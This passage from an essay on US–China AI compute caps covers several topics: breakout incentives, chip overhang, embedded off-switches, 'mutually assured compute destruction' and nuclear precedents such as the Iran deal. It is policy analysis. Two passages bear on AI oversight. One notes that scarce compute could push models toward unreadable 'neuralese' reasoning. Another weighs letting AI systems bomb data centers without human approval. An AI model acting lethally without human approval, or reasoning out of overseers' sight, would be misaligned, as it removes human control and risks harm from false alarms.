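Aarne and Petrie call promises of this kind balance-of-power guarantees. Their purpose is to keep AI from significantly changing the relative strength of the major states, either by limiting the developments and uses that would do so or by sharing the results. They list seven forms:

| Guarantee | What the parties would have to verify | What could still shift power |
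|---|---|---|
| Limits on training inputs | Size of models and data sets, FLOP used | Better algorithms, found faster by the side with more chips |
| Limit on total data-center compute | Where all the chips are | Better algorithms |
| Limit on capability | Test results that a developer can't fake | Running more copies of an equally good model |
| Sharing of leading models | That the leader shares its best model before using it | Differences in the number of chips |
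| Mutual veto over compute or new training runs | That each side's shut-off works | Whatever neither side is willing to veto |
| One joint project | That nobody develops frontier AI outside it | Influence within the project |
| Limits on armed forces, such as drone fleets | Numbers of weapons, and of civilian drones that could become weapons | Cyberattacks, better strategy, faster economic growth |

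A limit on total compute would be much easier to verify than a limit on capability. A veto over a rival's chips would mostly serve as leverage, because a lagging state that could switch them off could demand that the rival slow down or share its technology.

All of these require the leader to give up a large advantage and the parties to agree on what balance to preserve. The leader would therefore prefer what Aarne and Petrie call sovereignty guarantees. It would keep advancing but promise not to threaten other states' survival. For example, it could promise not to build defenses that could stop their nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union once limited missile defenses by treaty. But AI might lead to new ways of defeating a nuclear deterrent, and ruling those out could require monitoring a country's entire research system.

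A lagging state also has reason to refuse because it would be too far behind to do much about a broken promise by the time such an invention appeared. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect laggards to press for a balance-of-power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

### Which side would leave

A permanent freeze would mainly give the weaker side a reason to break out. China's rank would not improve however long it complied, and breaking out might be the only way to change that. The temptation would grow if Chinese factories were making chips that could not be used under the cap. The United States would have little reason to leave the freeze unless it came to believe that racing was fairly safe.

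If China is allowed to catch up, the temptation to leave shifts to the United States. China can wait, because its position improves every year that it complies, while the United States is strongest at the start. Suppose that in the earlier example, with a 40 percent risk from racing, the two countries agree that the United States gets 70 percent of control and China gets 30. Once they are level, each would expect half of control from a race but, given the risk, would accept a third. China can then reject its 30 percent and demand up to 67, which could leave the United States with much less than the 53 percent it originally required. An American government that foresaw this might refuse to sign, or leave while it was still ahead.

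Plan A tries to prevent this by destroying the new data centers if the deal fails. Forethought notes that each country would also keep chips in storage, in proportion to what it had before the deal. If the new data centers were destroyed in 2040, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to a tenth. The United States would regain its lead in chips, though China would keep the algorithms it had learned. China would therefore weaken its own position by punishing an American violation, so the United States might expect a violation to go unpunished.

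The effect of an equal ceiling depends on what it limits. If both countries could have only as many chips as China has today, the United States would have to switch off five sixths of its own, and few presidents would keep to that for long. Under an equal ceiling on capability, set at or a little above the level of today's best American models, the United States would give up much less. It would lose its lead of several months but keep its larger stock of chips, and China could reach the ceiling legally.

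That division probably has the best chance of satisfying both sides for a few years, but a small difference in growth could undo it. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of AI helping the American economy grow 150 percent a year while China's grows 100 percent. After ten years, the American economy would have grown about nine times as much as China's, even if the two countries' models had always been equally good.

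## Capacity that builds up under a cap

Most caps would leave the two governments with chips and techniques that they could not fully use. This unused capacity, often called overhang, is the basis of the strongest argument that a capped world is more fragile than open racing. If the cap collapsed, the parties would start racing again with all the capacity they had added since signing it.

### The race to rearm

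Nuclear strategists met this problem when they considered abolishing nuclear weapons. In 1962, Schelling published an essay on the role of deterrence in total disarmament. In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), he complained that he had seen no abolition plan that mentioned what would happen if a major war broke out afterward.

The knowledge needed to build warheads would survive a treaty that eliminated them. Schelling therefore thinks the useful question is how many weapons a country could have by a given date, not whether it has any now. He compares this to Switzerland, which doesn't really have an army but could have one tomorrow. The United States took about five years to build its first two bombs, but India, which has built bombs before, might need a few weeks or less.

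In his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation...* (2026), Schelling argues that if war looked likely after nuclear disarmament, every responsible government would have to assume that the others would start rebuilding their weapons, so it would start too. The first to finish might use its few weapons on the enemy's laboratories and plutonium, or threaten to unless the enemy let it search for and destroy them. Commandos or ordinary explosives might work just as well. The ability to rebuild sooner than the other side could alone decide the war. Schelling expected the former nuclear powers to keep rearmament plans ready for immediate use, which would turn every crisis into a nuclear crisis.

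Under a compute cap, governments would similarly stop short of building a dangerous system while keeping much of what they need to build one. But the United States and China would still have nuclear weapons, so whichever lost the race to restart could retaliate unless superintelligence let the winner disable the loser's missiles first. Governments should therefore be less nervous under a cap than in Schelling's disarmed world, at least if they doubt superintelligence could do this.

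The ability to rearm might also keep the peace. New Paradigms Forum's *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* traces this idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946, an American plan to put nuclear facilities under international control. Under the plan, a government that seized the facilities on its own soil would expect other governments to arm themselves in response. Schelling accepts that disarmed countries could deter each other by promising to match any rearmament promptly, but he adds that they might do so by rushing to build a weapon to use against the other side's nuclear facilities. This deterrence works best if rearming is slow and easy to see, and if neither side can destroy the other's means of rearming.

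Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replies that Schelling overrates a handful of bombs. They can destroy cities, but destroying cities has never won a war, and they are not much good for defeating armies. Bollfrass also argues that the great powers would never have disarmed without first improving their relations and setting up strong enforcement, so they would be slower to panic. The second point also applies to AI, since two governments that sign a strict cap presumably both think racing is dangerous. But this is more likely to be true in the year they sign than in a crisis ten years later, when other leaders may be in charge.

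### Dry tinder

Forethought compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire outside its gates, then builds enormous structures out of dry tinder to study and guide the fire safely. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, and the tinder stands for whatever would speed up that explosion if the deal failed.

Chips are the largest part of the capacity that builds up under a cap. By Forethought's reading of the plan, the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and that amount would grow another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On these estimates, an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

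The growth figures are fairly uncertain. With the lowest and highest growth rates in the plan, the speedup by 2040 ranges from about 240 to 1,600 times. The factor of five matters more, and so does the assumption that more chips speed up everything. Some experiments take a week however many chips a company has. The table shows how long a one-year explosion would take under different assumptions:

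| | Deal fails in 2033 | Deal fails in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold compute makes it five times faster | 15 days | 14 hours |
| The same, but 2 percent of the year's work can't go faster | 22 days | 8 days |
| The same, but 10 percent can't go faster | 50 days | 37 days |
| Tenfold compute only doubles the speed | 91 days | 23 days |

So an explosion might take a single day only if nearly everything speeds up, but it would be much faster than before even without that. Even 91 days is shorter than the 150-day delay in the middle column of the earlier warning-time example, although a government that needed only 18 days to detect a breakout and respond would be in time in five of the eight cases.

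The techniques that Plan A would publish but ban would accumulate too. Suppose each year's new techniques would make a chip 1.5 times as productive. After ten years, a violator who used them all would get 58 times as much out of every chip. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, since nobody would have tried these techniques at full scale and some would work less well than expected.

Forethought's third premise is that more and more companies and countries would have enough chips and techniques to start a dangerously fast explosion. If each project had a 1 percent chance of doing so in any year, the chance of at least one breakout in ten years would be 18 percent with two projects and 63 percent with ten. Plan A calls for several companies at comparable levels so that none can dominate the rest, and that may work if an explosion takes months. If it takes days, a violator could get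 far ahead of equally strong competitors before they knew anything had happened.

Forethought concludes from these premises that the pause would be unstable, because one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, and anyone who feared this would be tempted to go first. It also concludes that if the deal broke down into an open race, the race would be faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a deal. Without a deal, companies would use their chips as they got them, so an intelligence explosion in 2030 would have only the chips of 2030.

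The AI Futures Project knew about the problem and included the threat to destroy the data centers in Plan A to address it. Forethought remains sympathetic to the plan overall.

### How much the default risk matters

A faster explosion does little extra harm if one at the ordinary speed would very probably have killed everyone anyway. Forethought gives the example of someone who already thinks extinction is 99 percent likely, for whom a hundredfold speedup can't make things much worse. At the other extreme, the risk of extinction without a deal might be 10 percent, and a shortage of compute might prevent a software-driven explosion altogether. In that case, Plan A would create a new danger by ending the shortage.

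A short calculation shows what lies between these extremes. Let $r_0$ be the risk of catastrophe under open racing, $r_s$ the risk if the deal survives, $r_c$ the risk if it collapses, and $p$ the chance that it collapses. The deal is safer if

$$(1-p)\,r_s + p\,r_c < r_0$$

Suppose that a surviving deal leaves a 5 percent risk. Let p be 48 percent, the chance of collapse or serious impairment in the first ten years according to Plan A's own analysis. This is too high for collapse alone because it also includes serious impairment.

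| Risk under open racing | The deal is safer if the risk after a collapse is below |
|---|---|
| 10% | 15% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 40% | 78% |
| 51% or more | any level |

Someone who thinks open racing carries a 10 percent risk should reject the deal if a collapse would raise that risk by half or a little more, but someone who puts it at 51 percent should accept the deal even if every collapse were fatal. The critique is therefore weakest against the people most likely to propose a cap. It would matter more to a later government that inherited the cap and considered racing only moderately dangerous.

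Stored capacity could even help hold a deal together by giving everyone more to fear from its collapse. Schelling argues similarly in the Isegoria excerpts that a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if it makes its passengers more careful. Stored capacity would have this effect only if both governments think that an explosion would endanger whoever started it. A government confident that it could control its AI would see the same chips as a way to win faster.

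### Aschenbrenner on breakout

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that a treaty would probably not hold even at the start. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists that could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31 of its own. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion.

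A government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to sign a safety treaty will also understand what it would gain by winning the race to build it. It will therefore be tempted to cheat, and it will know that its rival is tempted too.

Aschenbrenner argues that arms control is less stable when a country could overwhelm the others through a crash program. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to large cuts but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by rushing to build more. A rush could be decisive if arsenals were very small or technology were changing quickly. He therefore thinks that a world with no nuclear weapons would be unstable, and that an AI treaty would be too if a few months' lead were decisive.

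His first premise is open to doubt. Aschenbrenner thinks that swarms of tiny drones could find and sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy noticed. Fearon's doubts about disarming a nuclear power apply here too, and IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that the drones would probably miss some launchers, which could leave dozens of warheads ready for retaliation. If that is right, an AI treaty between nuclear powers looks more like 1980s arms control than abolition.

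Breakout may not be easy, either. Aschenbrenner himself expected the largest training clusters to cost a trillion dollars and use 100 gigawatts of power, and nobody could build one that size in secret. A country with few chips would need years of conspicuous construction before it could break out. If a cap let companies keep adding data centers, however, that construction would already be finished, so his argument is much stronger against that kind of cap.

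His alternative is also far from stable. He wants the democracies to build a lead of perhaps two years, then offer China and others noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. But he expects tremendous incentives to strike first during the race, and the American lead is still only months.

### Belrose on sudden progress

Aschenbrenner worries about who would win if a treaty failed, but AI researcher Nora Belrose thinks that even a pause everyone obeyed could be dangerous when it ended. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), she argues that safety depends on feedback. Developers build a slightly stronger model, see what goes wrong and correct it, often with help from older models they have already tested. If capabilities jump when a pause ends, the new model may be far more capable than both its developers and the older models meant to help them.

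She expects a pause to cause such a jump. When she wrote, the computing power a dollar could buy had been doubling about every two and a half years, a sixteenfold increase in ten years. Most proposals for a pause did not cover hardware, so all of this improvement would become available for training once the pause ended. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarizes the objection by saying that a pause would replace gradual progress with sudden progress.

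Belrose also expected a pause to harm safety research by confining it to models no stronger than GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. She pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose AI to study. They mostly worked on theory, and she thought very little of it proved useful.

The hardware part of her argument has become stronger since then. She counted only improvements in how much compute a dollar buys, but the total stock of AI compute also grows because companies spend more. The stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate a sixteenfold increase would take about two and a half years. Her point about research is weaker now, because a pause adopted today would leave researchers with models far stronger than GPT-4 to study.

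Her argument also assumes that progress without a pause would be gradual. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic makes this less certain. If an intelligence explosion would happen anyway, a pause could make it faster but would not cause it.

Belrose mainly criticized a pause that some countries adopt and others ignore. A global cap on hardware would answer much of that criticism, but she also opposes a global pause because she thinks the institutions needed to enforce it could become a permanent worldwide tyranny.

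### Ways to limit stored capacity

A cap on chip production, which Forethought leans toward, would leave less capacity to store and so could make the deal more stable, but it has the serious drawback that it could make AI systems harder to control. Developers with plenty of compute can build very large models that write out their reasoning in words people can follow. If they had less, they would have to rely on more efficient methods and might turn sooner to "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that nobody can read.

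Forethought isn't sure which danger is greater, and proposes limiting data center construction first because that choice is easier to reverse. If unreadable models proved too risky, governments could let companies build more data centers, though this would take time. If governments had allowed the construction first and then found that they couldn't detect violations quickly enough, they would have to destroy very expensive chips, which few governments would be willing to do.

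The parties could go further and dismantle the supply chain. Rebuilding chip factories and the industry that makes their machines would take years and be hard to hide, which is what Schelling's deterrence by rearmament requires. But the United States and its partners know best how to make advanced chips and could probably restore production sooner, so China would have to accept that it might lose a race to rebuild. Everyone would also give up the chips that serve hospitals, businesses and ordinary users, as well as those that train new models.

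Scarcity also makes small violations more dangerous. In Plan A's scenario, inspectors locate about 65 chips for each of the 3 million or so that are missing, so governments that discovered a covert project could restart with far more compute than it had. If they had destroyed 99 percent of the located chips, only about 2 million would be left, and the covert project could have more compute than all the legal projects combined. Aschenbrenner's point about warheads applies here too, because a few hidden ones matter far more when the other side has none than when it has thousands. The hidden chips would eventually wear out, but they might last long enough to finish the project. Governments would therefore need to search much more thoroughly before they destroyed any chips.

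A ban on efficiency research, as in MIRI's draft, would address the other source of built-up capacity. But it can't erase what researchers already know, and it would stop some safety work too. Belrose argues that the two kinds of research are almost inseparable. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them both safer and much more useful. Officials would have to judge such projects one by one, and she expects their approval process to slow safety research substantially. Plan A avoids this by letting research continue, but the public list of dangerous methods would then keep growing.

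Finally, the parties could schedule the restart to return the stored capacity to companies gradually. Belrose doubts that governments would keep to a careful schedule, because they would quarrel over the date and because countries outside the pause would be catching up. Even if everyone kept to the schedule, growth would be fast. Suppose the stock of chips doubled every year during a five-year pause, leaving 32 times as many as at the start. If companies then took five years to bring the backlog into use while factories kept up the same pace, the compute in use would have to quadruple every year. Over ten years, it would still have to almost triple every year. If the parties let it only double each year, they would never use up the backlog, and a violator could still seize it.

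Limiting production makes a gradual restart much easier. If the stock of chips grew 26 percent a year, the lowest rate in Plan A's later years, it would roughly triple during a five-year pause. If the stock kept growing at that rate after the pause, bringing all of it into use over five years would require the compute in use to grow about 59 percent a year, which is slower than the stock of AI compute is growing now.

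## Incentives to break out or strike first in a crisis

A government that expects a cap to collapse may try to move first, either by breaking out itself or by attacking its rival. An attack is preemptive if it is launched because the government thinks its rival is about to act, and preventive if it is meant to stop a later, unfavorable shift in power. Bombing a data center to stop a cyberattack planned for tonight would be preemptive, while bombing it because a training run there will finish in three months would be preventive. Better information can prevent a preemptive attack by showing that the rival has no plans to act, but it can encourage a preventive one by confirming that the rival is pulling ahead.

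### Promises that nobody can rely on

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments should always be able to find a settlement they both prefer to fighting. Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that they sometimes fight anyway because neither can bind itself to keep the settlement. A state that is about to become stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but it will have good reason to break that promise later. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight while its own chances are still good.

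Powell finds that the danger comes from shifts in power that are both large and rapid. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 a year, and each values next year's share 10 percent less than this year's. A war would destroy a fifth of the value and give the rest to the winner. The rising state would win a war today with a probability of 30 percent, and this will grow to 70 percent. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 70 percent of 80, or 56 a year. If it waits until the shift is complete, its rival can demand 56 and leave it 44. The best the rising state can offer is to take nothing in the meantime. Adding up all future years, fighting now is worth 560 to the declining state, and peace is worth at most:

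| Time until the shift is complete | Value of peace to the declining state |
|---|---|
| None | 440 |
| One year | 496 |
| Two years | 546 |
| Three years | 592 |
| Five years | 669 |

With these numbers, the declining state fights if the shift takes two years or less, and can accept peace if it takes three. An AI breakout that takes weeks would be close to the top row. A shorter breakout time therefore makes an attack more likely, even if the eventual shift in power is no larger.

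Preemptive attacks can have the same cause. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) explain that, in Powell's analysis, a state that doesn't strike first gives its opponent the advantage, which amounts to a large, rapid shift in power. If the side that struck first in the example had a 70 percent chance of winning, each side could expect 56 by attacking first. Together they would want 112 out of 100, so no division would satisfy both. They would still do better to avoid the destruction by drawing lots with the same odds as a war, but the loser could refuse to accept the result.

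Other researchers are more hopeful. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't reassure its rival by limiting its own future power, as states do when they create demilitarized zones or abandon weapons programs. A compute cap would be such a limit. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes research by Debs and Monteiro, who argue that if everyone could see a military buildup, the threat of attack would deter it. In their account, preventive war requires uncertainty about what the other side is building. Inspections should therefore help if they detect a breakout early enough for the threat to work.

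Inspections don't help if accurate information is what pushes a state toward war. Powell points out that Britain moved toward war in 1939 as it became more certain that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede. He also describes a reason to attack that doesn't depend on a shift in power. A state that has to pay 5 a year forever to deter its rival would spend a total of 50 at the discount rate above, so it might prefer a war that costs 40 and removes the threat. A cap could reduce the cost of deterrence if inspections cost less than racing.

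### A crisis over Taiwan without a cap

Suppose that China blockades Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. The dates and quantities in this example are invented.

In an open race, each government knows which models the other's companies have released and where most of the large data centers are. It knows much less about the models that companies use internally. When the blockade begins, American companies lose most of their supply of new chips, while Chinese factories keep making weaker ones. Washington sees that its lead in hardware will shrink if the blockade lasts. Beijing fears that American companies will use their existing chips to make a breakthrough before that lead shrinks. Each government can therefore believe that waiting benefits the other.

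In the second week, American companies move chips from serving customers to training. Chinese analysts notice that the companies are limiting their customers' use, but they can't tell whether the chips are being used to plan military operations, find flaws in software or train a much stronger model. No agreement forbids any of these. Beijing's easiest response is to speed up its own work, which doesn't require accusing anyone. It might also sabotage an American data center, especially if it expects to be fighting the United States within days anyway.

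Each week of waiting weakens both sides' positions by an unknown amount. There is no clear point at which either side must act, but neither can be sure that its rival is still far from a decisive lead.

### The same crisis with a cap

Under a cap with good inspections, both governments enter a crisis over Taiwan knowing that no declared site is training a forbidden model. This should make the first days calmer, but the incentive to break out or strike first begins when they start preparing for war.

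On day 3, China asks American inspectors to leave several data centers that run military software. The United States closes some of its own to Chinese inspectors. On day 6, trucks remove 100,000 chips from a Chinese data center near the coast, where American missiles could easily reach them. On day 10, electricity use rises sharply at a closed inland site with a million chips.

All of this could be defensive, but it could also be the start of a breakout:

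| Sign | Defensive explanation | Aggressive explanation | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors leave | The site holds military secrets or may come under attack | The owner wants to hide a forbidden run | Sealed meters that keep reporting, or proof that the site is off |
| Chips move | The owner is dispersing them to protect them from missiles | The owner is supplying a hidden cluster | A count of the chips at their new location |
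| Power demand rises | The armed forces need more computing | A large training run has begun | Checks on network traffic and samples of the work |
| Researchers return to closed sites | They are repairing security flaws | They are restarting a banned program | Interviews, or a record of their assignments |

In the earlier breakout example, a million chips could complete a dangerous training run in 29 days. If the inland site began on day 3, it would finish on day 32, only 22 days after the rise in electricity use. The 100,000 chips that left on the trucks would need about 290 days, even if their owner installed them immediately. Washington could spend months negotiating about the trucks but would have to decide about the inland site within about three weeks. A cap that had kept every site below 100,000 chips would have removed much of this pressure, as long as the sites couldn't work together.

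Signs of a breakout, such as the expulsion of inspectors, are much weaker evidence in a crisis than in peacetime. Suppose Washington initially sees a 5 percent chance that China is breaking out. If China would expel inspectors with a probability of 90 percent when breaking out and 2 percent otherwise, an expulsion should raise Washington's estimate to about 70 percent. But if a war scare made China 60 percent likely to expel inspectors even when it was not breaking out, the estimate should rise only to about 7 percent. Officials who rely on warning signs drawn up in peacetime might therefore badly overestimate the danger.

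Several weak signs can add up. If the signs were independent, three of this strength would raise one government's estimate from 5 to 15 percent and a more suspicious government's from 10 to 27 percent. With the 20 percent tipping point used earlier, the more suspicious government would attack and the other would wait. In practice the signs wouldn't be independent, because a single order to prepare for war could cause all of them, and a government that counted them separately would be counting the same evidence several times.

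A compute cap gives both governments better information at the start of a crisis than an open race would. It can also create a sudden deadline if inspectors have to leave and large numbers of chips are ready to use. Moving military computing to small, separate sites before a crisis would help, because the armed forces could then keep their secrets without closing to inspectors any site large enough for a quick breakout.

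### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A addresses a breakout through the arrangement described earlier, under which each government could switch off or physically reach the data centers that the other builds after the deal begins. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction. Unlike Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relies on sabotage, it would make each side's vulnerability part of the deal.

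Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building an off-switch into AI chips. Thousands of independent security blocks inside each chip would check the digital signature on a license to operate. A fresh random number would prevent the owner from reusing an old license. The large number of blocks is meant to stop anyone from defeating the off-switch by tampering with a few of them.

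The data centers' location is a backup for governments that don't trust such technology. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that if the deal collapsed, Chinese forces could seize the American data centers in Mongolia, and American forces could seize the Chinese ones in Canada. He expects the staff to destroy their own chips first, which might keep deaths low. He wants the loss of the new chips to return both sides roughly to where they were before the deal, even if it ended for an unrelated reason, such as a war over Taiwan.

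If the threat works, a government that uses its new data centers to break out loses them before it can finish. But its rival has to be able to reach the chips in time. Forethought warns that a violator could secretly disable the off-switches, prepare to disrupt its rival's forces and fly in troops to defend the data centers. It suggests keeping each country's military away from its own data centers and from the countries around them. Preventing a breakout this way gets harder when more than two countries can start a fast intelligence explosion. If European data centers were within China's reach but not America's, the United States would have to rely on China to stop a European breakout. China and Europe could also break out together.

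### Does the threat create a reason to go first?

A nuclear first strike may be tempting because it can destroy weapons that the victim would use to retaliate. But switching off Chinese chips would not stop China from switching off American ones, as long as the Chinese officials who control the permissions don't depend on the disabled chips. The off-switch itself therefore gives little advantage to whoever uses it first, which is an important point in Plan A's favor.

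Friedman calls the exposed data centers economic hostages and argues that their owners could face a choice between using them and losing them. A government that expects its chips to stop working soon might start a forbidden run first, or copy out its best models while it can. Its rival, fearing this, might withdraw permission sooner. The pressure to act first would be greatest late in the deal, when a breakout might take only days and there would be no time to check a suspicious report.

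The two countries may also depend on the chips to different degrees. A critic who debated Plan A with the AI Futures Project imagines China triggering mutual destruction because it would hurt the United States more. Suppose the American economy produces 100 and loses 60 percent when the data centers stop, while China's produces 80 and loses 30 percent. The United States then produces 40 and China 56, so China is poorer but has moved from second place to first. A government that cares a great deal about rank could see this as a gain, particularly if it already expects a war.

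The critic also points out that radar can detect nuclear missiles in flight, so both sides know what would count as an attack. No comparable signal shows when an AI has become too dangerous. The critic compares this to relying on a panel of experts who often disagree to decide whether missiles are on their way. Plan A describes no formal procedure for settling disputes, and the critic asks whether the plan amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. It still thinks that having transparency and mutual destruction, with governments handling disputes case by case, is significantly better than having neither.

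Kokotajlo wants the punishment, destroying the chips, to be extremely harmful to the government that imposes it, so that no government uses it over a tariff dispute. If a Chinese company were developing something that only somewhat worried the US government, the two governments would argue and perhaps impose trade restrictions. They would destroy the chips only to prevent something even worse.

The risk of retaliation is also why Forethought doubts the threat. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops a government from attacking, but here it could stop a government from punishing a violation. When Luisa Rodriguez raised this objection in an interview with Kokotajlo, he accepted that a future president might be convinced that superintelligence had become safe, start building it and correctly judge that nobody would destroy the data centers in response. Other countries could then only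 hope that the president was right about its safety. Kokotajlo said this would still be better than today's race, because researchers would have had years to study the systems and the other governments would have judged the risk low enough to accept.

His answer is fairly persuasive about accidents if those governments understand the risk. It is less reassuring about deterrence, because a determined government could go ahead whenever uncertainty about the danger made its rivals hesitate.

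Forethought suggests making the threat more believable as stored capacity grows by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centers without human approval. Such systems would have to make almost no mistakes. If one checked for a breakout once a day and had a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten years would be about 31 percent. If each side had one system, the chance of at least one false alarm between them would be about 52 percent. An automatic system that only withdrew permission to run the chips would be much safer, since the government could restore permission after a mistake.

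Opinions also differ on whether countries would accept the arrangement. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who considers it an improvement that two to five actors could shut down everyone's compute, instead of a few deciding whom to exclude while exempting themselves. Kyle Corbitt, also quoted there, doubts that Canadian voters would welcome thousands of Chinese data centers placed in Canada because the United States could easily attack them there. Kokotajlo says another country could take Canada's place, and he thinks some would want the role because they could then destroy the data centers too. However, this would also give a third government the power to start a crisis.

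The arrangement discourages a breakout if the violator has to use its exposed chips, the other side notices quickly, and nobody doubts that it will respond. The last two conditions would matter most in a Taiwan crisis, which is also when they would be hardest to meet. If armed forces relied on the new data centers, each side would also have an ordinary military reason to switch off the other's chips at the start of a war.

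### When governments attack nuclear programs

Governments have faced a similar choice about whether to stop a rival from building nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps (the political scientist who argues for a faster AI race) studied cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. They found that governments were more likely to do so when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policies diverged, or when the target was highly autocratic. These findings are discouraging for the United States and China, which fought in Korea, disagree about much of world politics and have very different political systems.

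But the study counts both attacks and plans that leaders rejected, so it is better evidence of when a government feels threatened than of when it will strike. Some of the attacks also took place during ongoing wars. Because the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, it can't show how often a government would attack a nuclear-armed rival.

Successful attacks on nuclear reactors have had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret program. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt it. An attack on a data center might end a project or lead the victim to hide its next one.

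### Iran's year of warning

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the closest precedent for a limit based on breakout time. American officials defined breakout time as the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, not counting the additional time needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon. They estimated Iran's breakout time before the deal at two to three months and wanted to extend it to at least a year.

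The deal did this mainly by limiting centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and the stock of uranium that could go into them. Iran reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and could use 5,060 of them for enrichment. It could keep 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, far below the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. Inspectors monitored the sites. President Obama acknowledged that the breakout time could fall almost to zero after about 13 years, when some of the limits had expired.

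In May 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal, President Trump withdrew the United States and began restoring sanctions. The country that had demanded the restrictions was the first to leave. Astral Codex Ten cites the deal's short life as a reason not to assume that an AI agreement would last for decades.

Iran kept to the main limits for about another year and then exceeded them step by step. In 2021 it restricted inspections and began enriching uranium to 60 percent. A senior Pentagon official said in early 2023 that the breakout time had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days. Iran's rivals lost warning time both because Iran could break out faster and because inspectors could see less.

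On June 12, 2025, the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its obligations to inspectors. Israel attacked the next day, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet again. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on June 22, and a ceasefire followed two days later. Israel called its attack preemptive, but American intelligence agencies had said in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. The attack was mainly preventive by the definitions used here.

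A short breakout time can't fully explain when the attack came, since for about three years Iran had been within weeks of having enough uranium for a bomb. Attacking had probably become less risky more recently, because in 2024 Israel had destroyed many of Iran's air defenses and badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran relied on to retaliate. A government watching an AI rival could likewise tolerate a short breakout time for years and then attack when doing so became easier.

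The strikes severely damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but they did not settle the dispute and they made the remaining danger harder to measure. When the war began, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July, and inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was. In September, the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted came back into force. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, starting a much wider war.

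An AI breakout would be harder to reverse than a nuclear one in one respect, because a state that lost its data centers could keep copies of its models and methods, which are much easier to hide than 440 kilograms of uranium. The state would still need chips to use them, so bombing could delay a project for as long as replacement chips were scarce.

### When both rivals have nuclear weapons

Iran could not threaten the United States or Israel with nuclear retaliation, but the United States and China could threaten each other with it. In the example based on Powell's model, this threat could remove the reason for war. If a war destroyed at least half of what the states were fighting over, even the largest and fastest shift in power would not make fighting worthwhile, because the declining state could get at most 50 a year by fighting now and could always keep at least 50 by making concessions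 later.

Past cases suggest that nuclear weapons make governments more cautious. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test, but didn't. The United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and nobody has attacked its nuclear facilities since. These decisions had other causes too, including the damage that North Korea's conventional artillery could do to Seoul.

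A limited attack may still seem worth the risk. Suppose that sabotaging a data center destroyed only 2 percent of what was at stake but had a 10 percent chance of leading to a nuclear war that destroyed 90 percent. The expected loss would be about 11 percent, less than the 20 percent in the table. By the same arithmetic, a government could prefer to strike even if the shift in power would take four years. This calculation overstates the temptation, because sabotage would probably delay a rival rather than settle the dispute. But a government could still convince itself to strike by assuming that the attack would stay limited.

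Nuclear weapons also do not prevent every attack on the country that has them. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed Russian bombers that could carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. The two countries were already at war, and Ukraine could not have eliminated Russia's ability to retaliate. If China thought that an American AI project would soon be able to eliminate its ability to retaliate with nuclear missiles, it would have much more reason to risk an attack.

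Nuclear-armed India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of these sites every January. The United States and China could make a similar promise about data centers, which would reduce the fear of a surprise attack. But Plan A depends on each country being able to destroy the other's data centers, so they would have to limit the promise to older sites or make an exception for a proven breakout. If they made an exception, they would need to agree on what counts as proof before a crisis gave either of them a reason to dispute it.

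## How arms control treaties have fared under strain

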